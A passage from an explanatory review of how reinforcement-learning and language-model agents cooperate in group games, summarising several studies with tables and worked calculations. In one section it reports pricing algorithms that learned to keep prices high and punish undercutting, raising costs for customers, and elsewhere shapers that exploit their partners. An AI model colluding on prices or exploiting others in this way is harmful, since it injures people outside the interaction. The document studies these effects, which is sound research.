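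where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. In practice, the agent simulates many games to find a threshold for each point in time.

They compared the two agents in a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so a cooperative pair just hits the ball back and forth. In a risky version, the other player instead has a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which is the same loss on average.

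| | Own score against a copy of itself | Own score against a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges actions, standard game | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Judges outcomes, standard game | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Judges actions, risky game | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Judges outcomes, risky game | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

In the standard game, the simpler rule did at least as well on all three measures. In the risky game, a defector could score for some time before its partner suffered a loss, so it gained by defecting against the outcome-based agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer's guarantee that defectors don't gain applies only in the long run.

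An outcome-based rule has two weaknesses in groups, although it seems well suited to them because players often see only the total in the pot. An agent following the rule punishes everyone when it stops contributing, and it reacts slowly after a long history of cooperation. In the four-player pot, for example, the agent earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes, 24 if one other player doesn't, and 8 if only the agent does. With α = 0.05, its threshold is 0.95 × 32 + 0.05 × 8 = 30.8. If a member starts free-riding after 100 cooperative rounds, the agent's average payoff falls below the threshold in the 18th round of free-riding. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, this takes 177 rounds. The rule's long memory keeps the agent from overreacting to bad luck, but it also lets a player with a good record exploit the agent for longer.

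### One selfish agent among four imitators

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended built-in reciprocity to groups of five. They point out that the earlier method of switching between two policies is hard to apply in groups, because there may be no single cooperative policy to compare each agent's behavior with. If the group does best when some agents clean a river while others pick apples, an agent that isn't cleaning may or may not be free-riding.

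Each group contained one "innovator", which learned only from its own reward, and four "imitators". An imitator received the same kind of reward but was also penalized by the squared difference between its own niceness and the innovator's. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the number of times an agent had recently cleaned the river. In the other, the imitator learned what counts as nice by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's expected future reward. It added up these effects, with older actions counting less, and used the same estimates to judge its own actions.

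The five-player games were Cleanup and Harvest. Cleanup is a public goods game, because apples grow only if agents keep the river clean, and cleaning earns nothing. Selfish agents cleaned little, but groups with either kind of imitator cleaned much more and collected more apples in total. From time to time the innovator went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Eccles and colleagues measured how far into an episode the average apple was picked, as a fraction of the episode's length. Perfectly even harvesting would give 0.5, and selfish agents scored only 0.1. Groups with imitators also began by overharvesting, but later recovered and harvested more sustainably.

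Eccles and colleagues tested whether reciprocity was keeping the innovator cooperative. They took an innovator that had trained with imitators in Cleanup and let several copies of it continue learning together, without the imitators. Contributions and rewards quickly fell, because the innovator no longer had partners that made contributing worthwhile. In another test, agents that copied the innovator's general behaviour, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish ones.

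These results are the clearest case of learned reciprocity supporting cooperation in a group of more than two. But the design leaves out much of what makes cooperation in groups difficult. The imitators matched only the innovator, so a single agent could influence all four of them. With m = 0.4 and w = 0.9, a learner in a group of five needs partners with a slope of 0.78 if they match the group's average, but only 0.42 if all four match the learner directly. There was also only one selfish agent. With two, the imitators would have had to choose whom to match, and if only one selfish agent cooperated, any response would have hurt or rewarded both.

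Measurements of influence between the agents in Cleanup are consistent with this. With the hand-written definition of niceness, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for every other pairing. With learned niceness, it was only 0.35, compared with about 0.2 for the other pairings. Influence between ordinary selfish agents was 0.27, so learned niceness did produce a response, but a much weaker one than the hand-written definition did.

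### Learning that takes the partners' learning into account

A selfish agent might also learn to reciprocate if it took into account that its partners are learning too. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In one form, the agent estimates how its partner's policy will change after the next learning step and adjusts its own policy accordingly. This requires access to the partner's policy or an assumption about how the partner learns. In another form, the agent treats a long series of games as a single task. The partner learns after each game, but the agent changes its policy only at the end of the series, so it can find out which behaviour led the partner to learn something useful to the agent.

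In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended both forms from two players to groups of three to five. Each series consisted of 1,000 games of 100 rounds. Groups with one shaper generally earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners, but the advantage shrank as players were added, and Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not work well in very large groups.

Higher total earnings also did not mean that everyone cooperated. In all the three-player games, the shaper exploited its partners. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 2 points for each other player who cooperates and 1 more for defecting. Three players earn 12 points in total if all cooperate and 3 if all defect. If one defects and gets the other two to cooperate, it earns 5 and they earn 2 each, for a total of 9. That is 6 points more than when all defect, and the defector gets 4 of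 them.

Adding shapers to the prisoner's dilemma helped only until they made up about a third of the group. Total earnings fell when shapers were the majority, and Souly and colleagues attribute this to too many shapers exploiting the few remaining ordinary learners. In games where most players had to cooperate for anyone to benefit, two shapers could coordinate in a group of three, but shapers in larger groups failed to coordinate.

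Difficulty did not depend on group size alone. One game required three cooperators to produce the benefit, whether the group had four members or five. Players who choose at random reach three cooperators 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group was more likely to produce the benefit by chance.

More recently, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas without telling them anything about how their partners learn. Half the games were against another learner, and half were against a fixed program that responded to the last round according to randomly chosen probabilities. The agents had to work out from the play so far which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed programs,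 or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues traced the result in stages:

- An agent that trained only with the fixed programs learned to adapt to its partner during a game.
- A new agent that trained against this adaptable one learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.
- Two extortioners that trained against each other pushed each other towards cooperation.

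So agents that adapt to their partners become exploitable, and when both sides try to exploit this, both end up cooperating.

The experiment had only two players, and the mechanism may not carry over easily to groups. Hilbe and colleagues' work on alliances found that a single player's power to extort shrinks as the group grows. If each agent has less influence over the others, extortioners should also face less pressure to cooperate. Shaping also doesn't lead to cooperation if only one side does it. In the prisoner's dilemma in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), where both players were language-model agents, the shaper left its partner with a lower payoff than mutual defection would have given.

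Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, to a simulated market with five companies and three investors by default. Companies decide how much to spend on slowing climate change, which benefits all of them. The method changes what an agent learns from each action. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better it is than the agent's usual result in that situation. Instead of its own advantage alone, the agent uses

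own advantage + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (sum of the others' advantages),

where γ is the weight of the next round's reward, β sets the strength of the effect, and older advantages count less.

The formula resembles reciprocity because an agent that has recently done well learns to help the others, and one that has done badly learns to harm them. In the four-player pot, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 and gives the others 1.2 in total. Ignoring later effects, the method favours contributing if βγ times the agent's past advantages is above 0.5. But the past term is the same for every other agent, whoever caused the good or bad results. An agent that has suffered from one free-rider therefore turns against everyone, just as tit-for-tat does in a group.

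In the simulation, agents using the method achieved more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those given extra rewards for investing in climate-conscious companies, which is encouraging for a setting with more than two players. However, the original market was barely a dilemma. Extra rewards for helping the group made little difference until Duque and colleagues made the climate 70 times more responsive to spending.

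### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Ordinary Q-learners can learn something close to reciprocity without any of these additions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had them set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm's input was the prices all the firms charged in the last period, and its only reward was its own firm's profit. Cooperating here means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other firms.

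The algorithms learned to charge more than competitive firms would. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what the firms could earn by setting prices jointly, two firms reached 85% on average, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. When the researchers forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to about their earlier level.

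The algorithms had a memory that Mintz and Fu's agents lacked, and they trained for a very long time in a market that otherwise didn't change. Memory alone can't be the explanation, since the learners that Badjatiya and colleagues describe could see the last round and still defected. Exploration may matter more. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices may arise because algorithms explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. The high contributions in Mintz and Fu's simulations likely have a similar cause. The response to the forced price cut is stronger evidence of reciprocity than the high prices are, though it comes from one kind of simulated market.

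Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two stations, only if both had adopted it. This suggests that competition weakened, but we can't tell from it whether the software had learned to punish price cuts, or even whether it used reinforcement learning.

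Contributions in the public goods game affect only the players, but when firms keep prices high, their customers pay more. If we looked only at the agents' own rewards, the pricing algorithms would count as successful cooperation in groups of up to four. A method that teaches five agents not to overharvest a shared orchard might also teach five sellers not to undercut each other.

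## Do language-model agents respond to what the group did?

The pricing algorithms learned by adjusting to their own profits over a very long run of play, but the parameters of the language models in the studies below stay fixed during play. Any response to the group therefore comes from reading the history of the game. In some studies, the model receives that history in a prompt and chooses an action each round. In others, it writes a strategy before the game, and a program applies the strategy to the history.

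As before, calculations without a named source are original.

### Strategies written before the game

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies in advance, which made it practical to test groups of hundreds. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned the description into Python code. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini at low reasoning effort. All three are light, inexpensive models, much less capable than the strongest of late 2026.

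Willis and colleagues prompted each model for strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude. They used four words, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", for the collective attitude and four others, such as "opportunistic" and "selfish", for the selfish one. They collected 512 strategies per model and attitude for each of three games.

One was the public goods game with all-or-nothing contributions, b = 2 and c = 1, as in the earlier examples. It lasted 20 rounds, and the players knew this. A strategy could use the number of others who contributed in each past round, but not who they were. According to the prompt, the other players were independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms. The prompt also included a question about what the strategy would do in the last round, and that question may have encouraged defection there.

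Willis and colleagues tested how each strategy responds to every possible history of three partners in a seven-round game. Zero to three partners can contribute in each round, which gives 5,461 histories. Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time on average, GPT's 67% and Gemini's 39%. Their selfish strategies contributed 8%, 9% and 14% of the time, respectively.

Willis and colleagues compared these strategies with threshold tit-for-tat. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were closer to the version that cooperates if at least one other player did, and Gemini's were closest to the strict version, which cooperates only if all three others did. The comparison probably makes Gemini's strategies look stricter than they are, because three quarters of the histories lead up to the last round, where Gemini's were the only collective strategies that often defected.

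The paper also prints the code of the strategy nearest the centre of each set. We can use that code to work out how likely each collective strategy is to contribute in a middle round when the group has four members.

| Central collective strategy | No others contributed | One did | Two did | Three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT, after contributing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
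| GPT, after not contributing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, after contributing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini, after not contributing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT's strategy contributes if at least half the group, counting itself, contributed in the last round. Gemini's strategy is a moody conditional cooperator, meaning it responds to the others only after contributing itself.

None of the three strategies punishes a lone free-rider in a group of four, because each of the other members still sees two others contributing. Like threshold tit-for-tat with k = 2, they respond to the group but tolerate too much free-riding to deter it.

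The selfish strategies also respond to what the group did. Claude's central selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes with probability 25% if two others did and 50% if all three did. GPT's strategy contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row and the number contributing has not fallen.

### When more of the group is selfish

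Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare as the group's total earnings, scaled from the lowest possible total to the highest. In the public goods game, this measure equals the share of choices that are contributions, because every contribution adds one point to the group's total.

For Claude and GPT, welfare collapsed when the selfish share reached about 60%. The central collective strategies may explain why the collapse is so sudden. In a large group, all three keep contributing reliably only while about half the members do. Once contributions fall below that level, some members stop, which gives others a reason to stop too. Welfare collapses at a selfish share slightly above one half, perhaps because other strategies in each set are more tolerant and some selfish strategies contribute, though almost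 nobody contributed when most of a group used GPT's selfish strategies.

Of the three models, Gemini's groups did best as the share of selfish strategies grew, and they achieved good welfare even when every strategy was selfish. This is surprising because Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative. Willis and colleagues attribute the result to Gemini's selfish strategies, which were far more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round.

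The ranking changed in the other two games. In a collective-risk game, every member received 2 points if at least half the group contributed, so contributions beyond that were wasted. Groups did best when about half their strategies were collective, and contributed too much when more were. In a common-pool game, members harvested from a stock that shrank if too many took a lot. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size when they filled the group. Gemini's strategies did well with any mixture in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even an entirely collective group reached only 50% of the welfare range, a problem that a developer testing only groups of four would have missed.

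### When users copy whoever earns more

In the third part of the study, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, then played in random groups. Each user then compared its earnings with those of another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's choice. Users could see that choice but not the code. They also occasionally switched at random. The results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

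| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues think that selection between groups probably explains the better results in small groups. A group of four sometimes contains only collective strategies, and its members then earn so much that others copy them. If 40% of users are collective, a collective user's three partners in a group of four are all collective 6% of the time, while the 63 partners in a group of 64 practically never are.

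Group size has two other effects. For each point contributed, a member gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. In a large group, one member's choice also rarely affects whether the others keep contributing.

Suppose that 60% of users are collective and follow GPT's central strategy, while the rest are selfish and never contribute. After the first round, selfish users earn about 0.32 points more per round than collective users in groups of four, and about 0.92 points more in groups of 64. The share of collective users therefore falls much faster in the large groups. Once it has dropped to 40%, half of the small groups still have, by chance, enough collective users to keep contributing, compared with only about 7% of the large groups.

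In the public goods game, selfishness is still an advantage in small groups, but a smaller one than in large groups. If earnings had no effect on whom users copied, half the users would be collective in the long run, compared with 40% in the simulation. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to earnings, the collective share in groups of four fell to 18% and welfare to 49%. When they made users a quarter as sensitive, the share was 53%. The gap between group sizes remained in both cases.

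Strategies labelled selfish also made many of the contributions behind the 65%. Even if the 40% of users with collective strategies had contributed in every round, the rest would have had to contribute at least 42% of the time for the total to reach 65%. In groups of 64, where only 4% of all choices were contributions, the collective strategies contributed at most about 36% of the time. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a strategy does, because both kinds respond to the group.

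The simulation points to a risk in large anonymous groups, but it isn't a forecast. Real users have reasons other than earnings for choosing a model, and they may change their instructions when results are poor. A strategy written once also can't respond to anything its code doesn't cover.

### Taking the place of people in an experiment

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the Zaragoza network experiment with a language-model agent in place of every participant. They kept the same payoffs and used both the grid and the irregular network. Each agent chose an action in every round.

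The researchers tested nine open-weight models on the grid: four versions of Llama 3.1, one Llama 4 model, two versions of DeepSeek LLM, Qwen3 32B and a small SmolLM model. Two of the Llama models had altered alignment training. All nine were already behind the best open-weight models of late 2026, and further behind the strongest models overall. They cooperated at very different rates, and Qwen3 32B cooperated most. The Llama 4 model came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for most of the remaining tests.

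The Llama 4 agents reproduced the overall course of the experiment. Cooperation fell early and then settled at similar levels on both networks. On the grid, the share of agents cooperating in a given round differed from the human share by about 8 percentage points on average. The researchers chose the model for its fit to the same human data, so this agreement is limited evidence that the agents behave like people. The behaviour of individual agents is a better test, and it matched human behaviour poorly.

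| | People, grid | Agents, grid | People, irregular network | Agents, irregular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 37% | 29% | 41% | 31% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation) | 17 points | 7 points | 16 points | 15 points |

On the grid, the agents hardly differed from one another in how often they cooperated. If identical players each cooperated at random 29% of the time, their cooperation rates over 50 rounds would still vary by about 6 percentage points. The agents on the irregular network varied almost as much as people did, probably in part because some had many more neighbours than others. When neighbours changed every round, people varied by 21 points on both networks, and the agents by only 5 to 9.

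The agents also followed different rules from people. On the grid, their chance of cooperating differed from the human one by an average of 39 percentage points after they had cooperated and 22 points after they had defected. They usually reacted more strongly to their neighbours than people did. People who have just defected tend to cooperate slightly less when more neighbours cooperate, whereas agents that had just defected cooperated more. In that respect, they were closer to tit-for-tat than to moody conditional cooperation.

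Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some agents with ones that chose at random, since some people in the original experiment may have done so. With 20% random players, several measures improved, but the response rules still didn't match the human ones. With 50%, the distribution of individual cooperation rates on the grid came closest to the human one. Adding any second type of player to a nearly uniform population would make it more varied, so this result doesn't mean that half the participants were choosing at random.

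Some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. Each agent saw its neighbours' actions and earnings from the previous round only, whereas people could remember earlier rounds. The published prompts also give the full payoff rules only in the first round, so unless the software carried them over, agents later had to rely on what they could infer from the earnings. The agents' stated goal was to maximise their own earnings. They were also told that their neighbours were human, which the researchers report substantially affected their behaviour, so they might respond differently if they knew their neighbours were other agents.

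### Matching without the usual decline

A contribution table gives a more direct measure of conditional cooperation. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used one to test Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in the standard four-player game with m = 0.4. These are small, older models, much less capable than the strongest of late 2026.

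Larger models matched the others' contributions more closely. At a middle setting for randomness, an extra token from the others raised an agent's contribution by 0.18 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.27 for the 7-billion model and 0.57 for the 32-billion model. Across all settings, this increase ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for the largest model, similar to what is found in people.

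In ordinary play over ten rounds, however, the agents' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The only agents whose contributions fell were a few 3-billion-parameter models that were given a competitive description of the game.

Teo concludes that the agents are "static level-k players". In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 play, and so on. According to Teo, a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associates with a type of game, then stays at that level instead of updating its beliefs as it plays.

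Flat contributions are weak evidence that agents ignore the group, because agents that respond to each other can also produce them. Suppose an agent gives 4.3 tokens when the others give nothing, and 0.57 more for each token in their average. Four such agents who start at 10 tokens will stay there, since 4.3 + 0.57 × 10 = 10. If a permanent free-rider replaced one of them, the other three would drop to about 7 tokens each, whereas agents that ignore the group would stay at 10.

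Teo's evidence from the end of the game is stronger. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so it responded to the type of game. But it still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the tests where the prompt said that this was the final round. A selfish player has no reason to do that, and people usually give less in the last round.

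Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that contributions clearly declined in a similar game. Three agents played ten rounds, knew when the game would end and saw everyone's past actions and payoffs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. About 40–60% of agents contributed at first. Far fewer did by the end, when most agents in a group were making the same uncooperative choice.

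Cooperation also rose as the multiplier on the pot increased from 1.1 to 2.0 to 2.9. With three players, m was 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97, all below 1, so a selfish agent should contribute nothing in any of the games. The agents therefore weren't simply maximising their own earnings, although telling them to be selfish cut cooperation to 2% or less. The differences between models are uncertain because each condition had only six to ten runs.

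### Responding to partners but not to risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from five providers: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose models that a company might use to run many agents, so these too are less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total is below the target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target with equal contributions leaves each player with 20 units for certain, while contributing nothing leaves them with 40(1 − p) on average. The group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when p is above one half.

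When all six players were copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed about 35. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent. In a human experiment with the same rules, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

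These agents did respond to other players, though. Huynh and colleagues put one agent in a group with five scripted players who always contributed the same amount. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the agent's contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type. The paper's title therefore describes the agents' response to risk better than their response to other players.

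| Total contributed by the agent | Beside five who always gave 0 | Beside five who always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

A conditional cooperator in a public goods game would give more in the second column, and only Claude clearly did. But in this game the best response is to contribute nothing in either case, because the target is either out of reach or certain to be met. Agents need a few rounds to recognise this, so early contributions may be reasonable. Contributions after the outcome is settled are harder to defend. Claude, Gemini and GPT made few or none, while Qwen and Grok kept giving large amounts. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

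In mixed groups, one agent that withholds its last contribution can make the whole group miss its target. When one more round of equal contributions would reach the target and only the last round remained, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, and agents that give exactly their share leave no margin if another agent gives less. Groups whose other members were Claude or Grok contributed more than the minimum, so they could reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

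Most models also took advantage of generous partners. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, and Gemini and Claude also gave less than an equal share. This is the opposite of matching, although it makes sense once the others have contributed enough to reach the target.

Huynh and colleagues then asked some agents, in separate calls, which would earn more: contributing equally and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount in the game. A very risk-averse player might do this deliberately when the risk is small, but risk aversion can't explain why Claude and Gemini contributed when there was no risk.

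When the prompt stated that only the agent's own final cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Replacing words such as "disaster" and "must" with neutral ones had little effect on most models. The standard prompt gave the agents no goal, so they may have assumed that anyone describing a shared target wants the group to reach it. This cooperation could disappear when a user asks an agent to earn as much as possible.

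With a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. With 30 agents, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In a population of six, everyone is in the same group, so whoever contributes least always earns most. The larger population helped because it was still divided into groups of six, so an agent could also copy members of more successful groups. This does not contradict what Willis and colleagues found, because they kept the population at 512 and made the groups larger.

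### Units and languages

An agent's cooperation can change even when the game stays the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a two-player prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a player who cares only about the payoffs, because it doesn't change which action earns more or by what proportion.

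They ran 10,000 games with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, again mostly the lighter or cheaper models of their families. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative.

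The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. The Arabic and Chinese versions described the payoffs as penalties but asked the agent to maximise its reward, so some of the differences may come from the wording rather than the language. In the three-player game of 2025, agents prompted in Vietnamese usually stopped contributing sooner than those prompted in English. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may be more strongly associated with fairness in the training data, but they didn't test this.

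An agent's own last action generally predicted its next action better than its partner's last action did, as Han and colleagues also report. This resembles the moody pattern in people and is hard to interpret for the same reason. Pooling data from agents given cooperative instructions and agents given selfish ones could produce the pattern even if an agent's last action had no effect on its next.

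The experiment had only two players, so it doesn't show how scale or language affects a group. But it means a cooperation rate measured with one set of numbers and one prompt may not hold for different numbers or a different prompt, even with the same model and game.

### Why the group studies disagree

The five group studies gave their agents quite different information.

| Study | What the agent could use | Aim in the prompt | Known last round |
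|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Number of contributors in each past round | Be collective or selfish | Yes |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Neighbours' actions and payoffs in the last round | Maximise own earnings | No |
| Teo | Own history and others' anonymous contributions | Varied | Varied |
| Huynh and colleagues (2025) | Everyone's past actions and payoffs | Be cooperative or selfish | Yes |
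| Huynh and colleagues (2026) | Every member's past contributions, but not the total | None in the standard prompt | Yes |

Cooperation fell over time in the network experiment and in the three-player game of 2025, but not in Teo's. Where it fell, the agents saw payoffs as well as actions, so they could easily see that free-riders earned more. The agents in the network experiment also had an explicit goal of earning as much as possible. Either the visible payoffs or this goal could explain the difference, but so could differences between the models, and no study varied all three separately.

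The results for the last round conflict even within one family of models. Qwen 2.5 contributed its usual amount, while the newer and much larger Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing. The two models also played different games, and how often Qwen3-235B stopped contributing varied widely when Huynh and colleagues reworded the prompt. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which capable models defected in the last round of a finite game. Perhaps, then, only larger models plan for the end of a game.

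The strongest models of late 2026 may not behave like the ones in these studies. More capable models might recognise free-riding sooner and respond more selectively, but they might also be quicker to see that free-riding earns more. Teo cites two studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason contributed less in public goods games. But what Claude and Gemini did differed from what they said would earn the most, which suggests that better calculation alone may not change how an agent plays.

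A useful test of any of these models would start with a group that is already cooperating and then make one member stop contributing. Researchers could separately vary whether the others see who stopped, whether they see the payoffs, and whether their instructions mention their own earnings. Agents that respond to the group should contribute less after the change than in an otherwise identical game where everyone keeps contributing. If the agents can see who stopped, researchers could also ask them to predict each member's contributions, to check whether the predictions fall for the whole group or only for the free-rider.

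## What makes it reasonable to expect cooperation from everyone?

In a standard group of four, one known free-rider is enough to make a fair-minded player stop contributing, and large groups of language-model agents can collapse when somewhat more than half of them use selfish strategies. Conditional cooperators in these groups have good reason to hold back, however good their intentions, until they have grounds for expecting more from the others.

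As before, calculations without a named source are original.

### Punishing one player at a time

In an ordinary public goods game, players can retaliate only by withdrawing their contributions, which hurts everyone. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players retaliate against one person instead, by paying to reduce that person's earnings after each round. Groups of four played ten rounds. Some players stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new one every round.

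Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, report that punishment raised contributions in both versions, by 1.65 standard deviations in fixed groups and 1.35 in changing ones. They combined 187 experimental results and found a smaller average effect, 0.70 standard deviations for punishment and 0.51 for rewards. The difference between punishment and rewards was not significant.

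The effect of punishment also varied widely across sixteen samples of participants who played the same ten-round game. Punishment raised cooperation by 2.14 standard deviations in Australia but had almost no effect in Greece, Saudi Arabia or Oman. Fehr and Gächter's Swiss participants were therefore unusually responsive, and the option to punish doesn't guarantee that a group will cooperate.

In the most common design, each token a punisher spends takes three from the target. Suppose a free-rider in the four-player pot with m = 0.4 has earned 44 tokens and the three contributors 24 each. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free-rider ends up with 26, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing, and the contributors keep 22 each. If one contributor stopped contributing instead, the free-rider would end up with more than 26 tokens and the other contributors with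 fewer than 22 each.

Punishment also lets a conditional cooperator expect everyone to contribute without believing that everyone is fair-minded, as long as enough players are willing to punish. Free-riding gains a player 12 tokens, so even a selfish player will contribute if it expects the others to spend more than 4 tokens on punishing it.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishment is also a contribution to a common good, because the punisher pays for it and every contributor benefits if the free-rider reforms. In a lasting group, even a selfish player might punish alone. Spending 5 tokens takes 15 from the free-rider, and if the free-rider then starts contributing, the punisher earns 8 more tokens in every later round. The player would still prefer that someone else pay. When groups change every round, most of the benefit goes to strangers, which may be why Balliet and colleagues found that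 punishment works better in groups that stay together.

Fairness doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the player from Fehr and Schmidt's model with α = 1 and β = 0.8 is the only one to spend a token on punishment, it closes the gap to the free-rider by 2 tokens but falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. These effects cancel out, leaving the player with only the loss of its token. But if the other two are also punishing, keeping the token would put the player ahead of them and further behind the free-rider. That would lower its satisfaction by 1.2 points, more than the token is worth to it. So this player punishes only if it expects the other contributors to punish too.

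An outside authority could avoid this problem by imposing fines itself. Balliet and colleagues found no significant difference between sanctions from an authority and sanctions from other players. They also found that sanctions work better when they cost something to impose, and suggest that people see a willingness to pay as a sign of concern for the group.

They also warn that sanctions can be effective without being efficient. In the example, punishment destroys 24 tokens in one round, and a reformed free-rider adds 12 tokens a round to the group's earnings, so the group needs two rounds of full cooperation to break even.

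### Language models that could choose sanctions

When people can choose whether to live with sanctions, most eventually do. In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), participants could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many initially chose the group without them, but by the end about 93% had joined the group with sanctions.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choice. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, and the prompt gave them no goal. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other, with each token either adding 1 to another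 member's earnings or subtracting 3. Agents saw everyone's past choices, but the other agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
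| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
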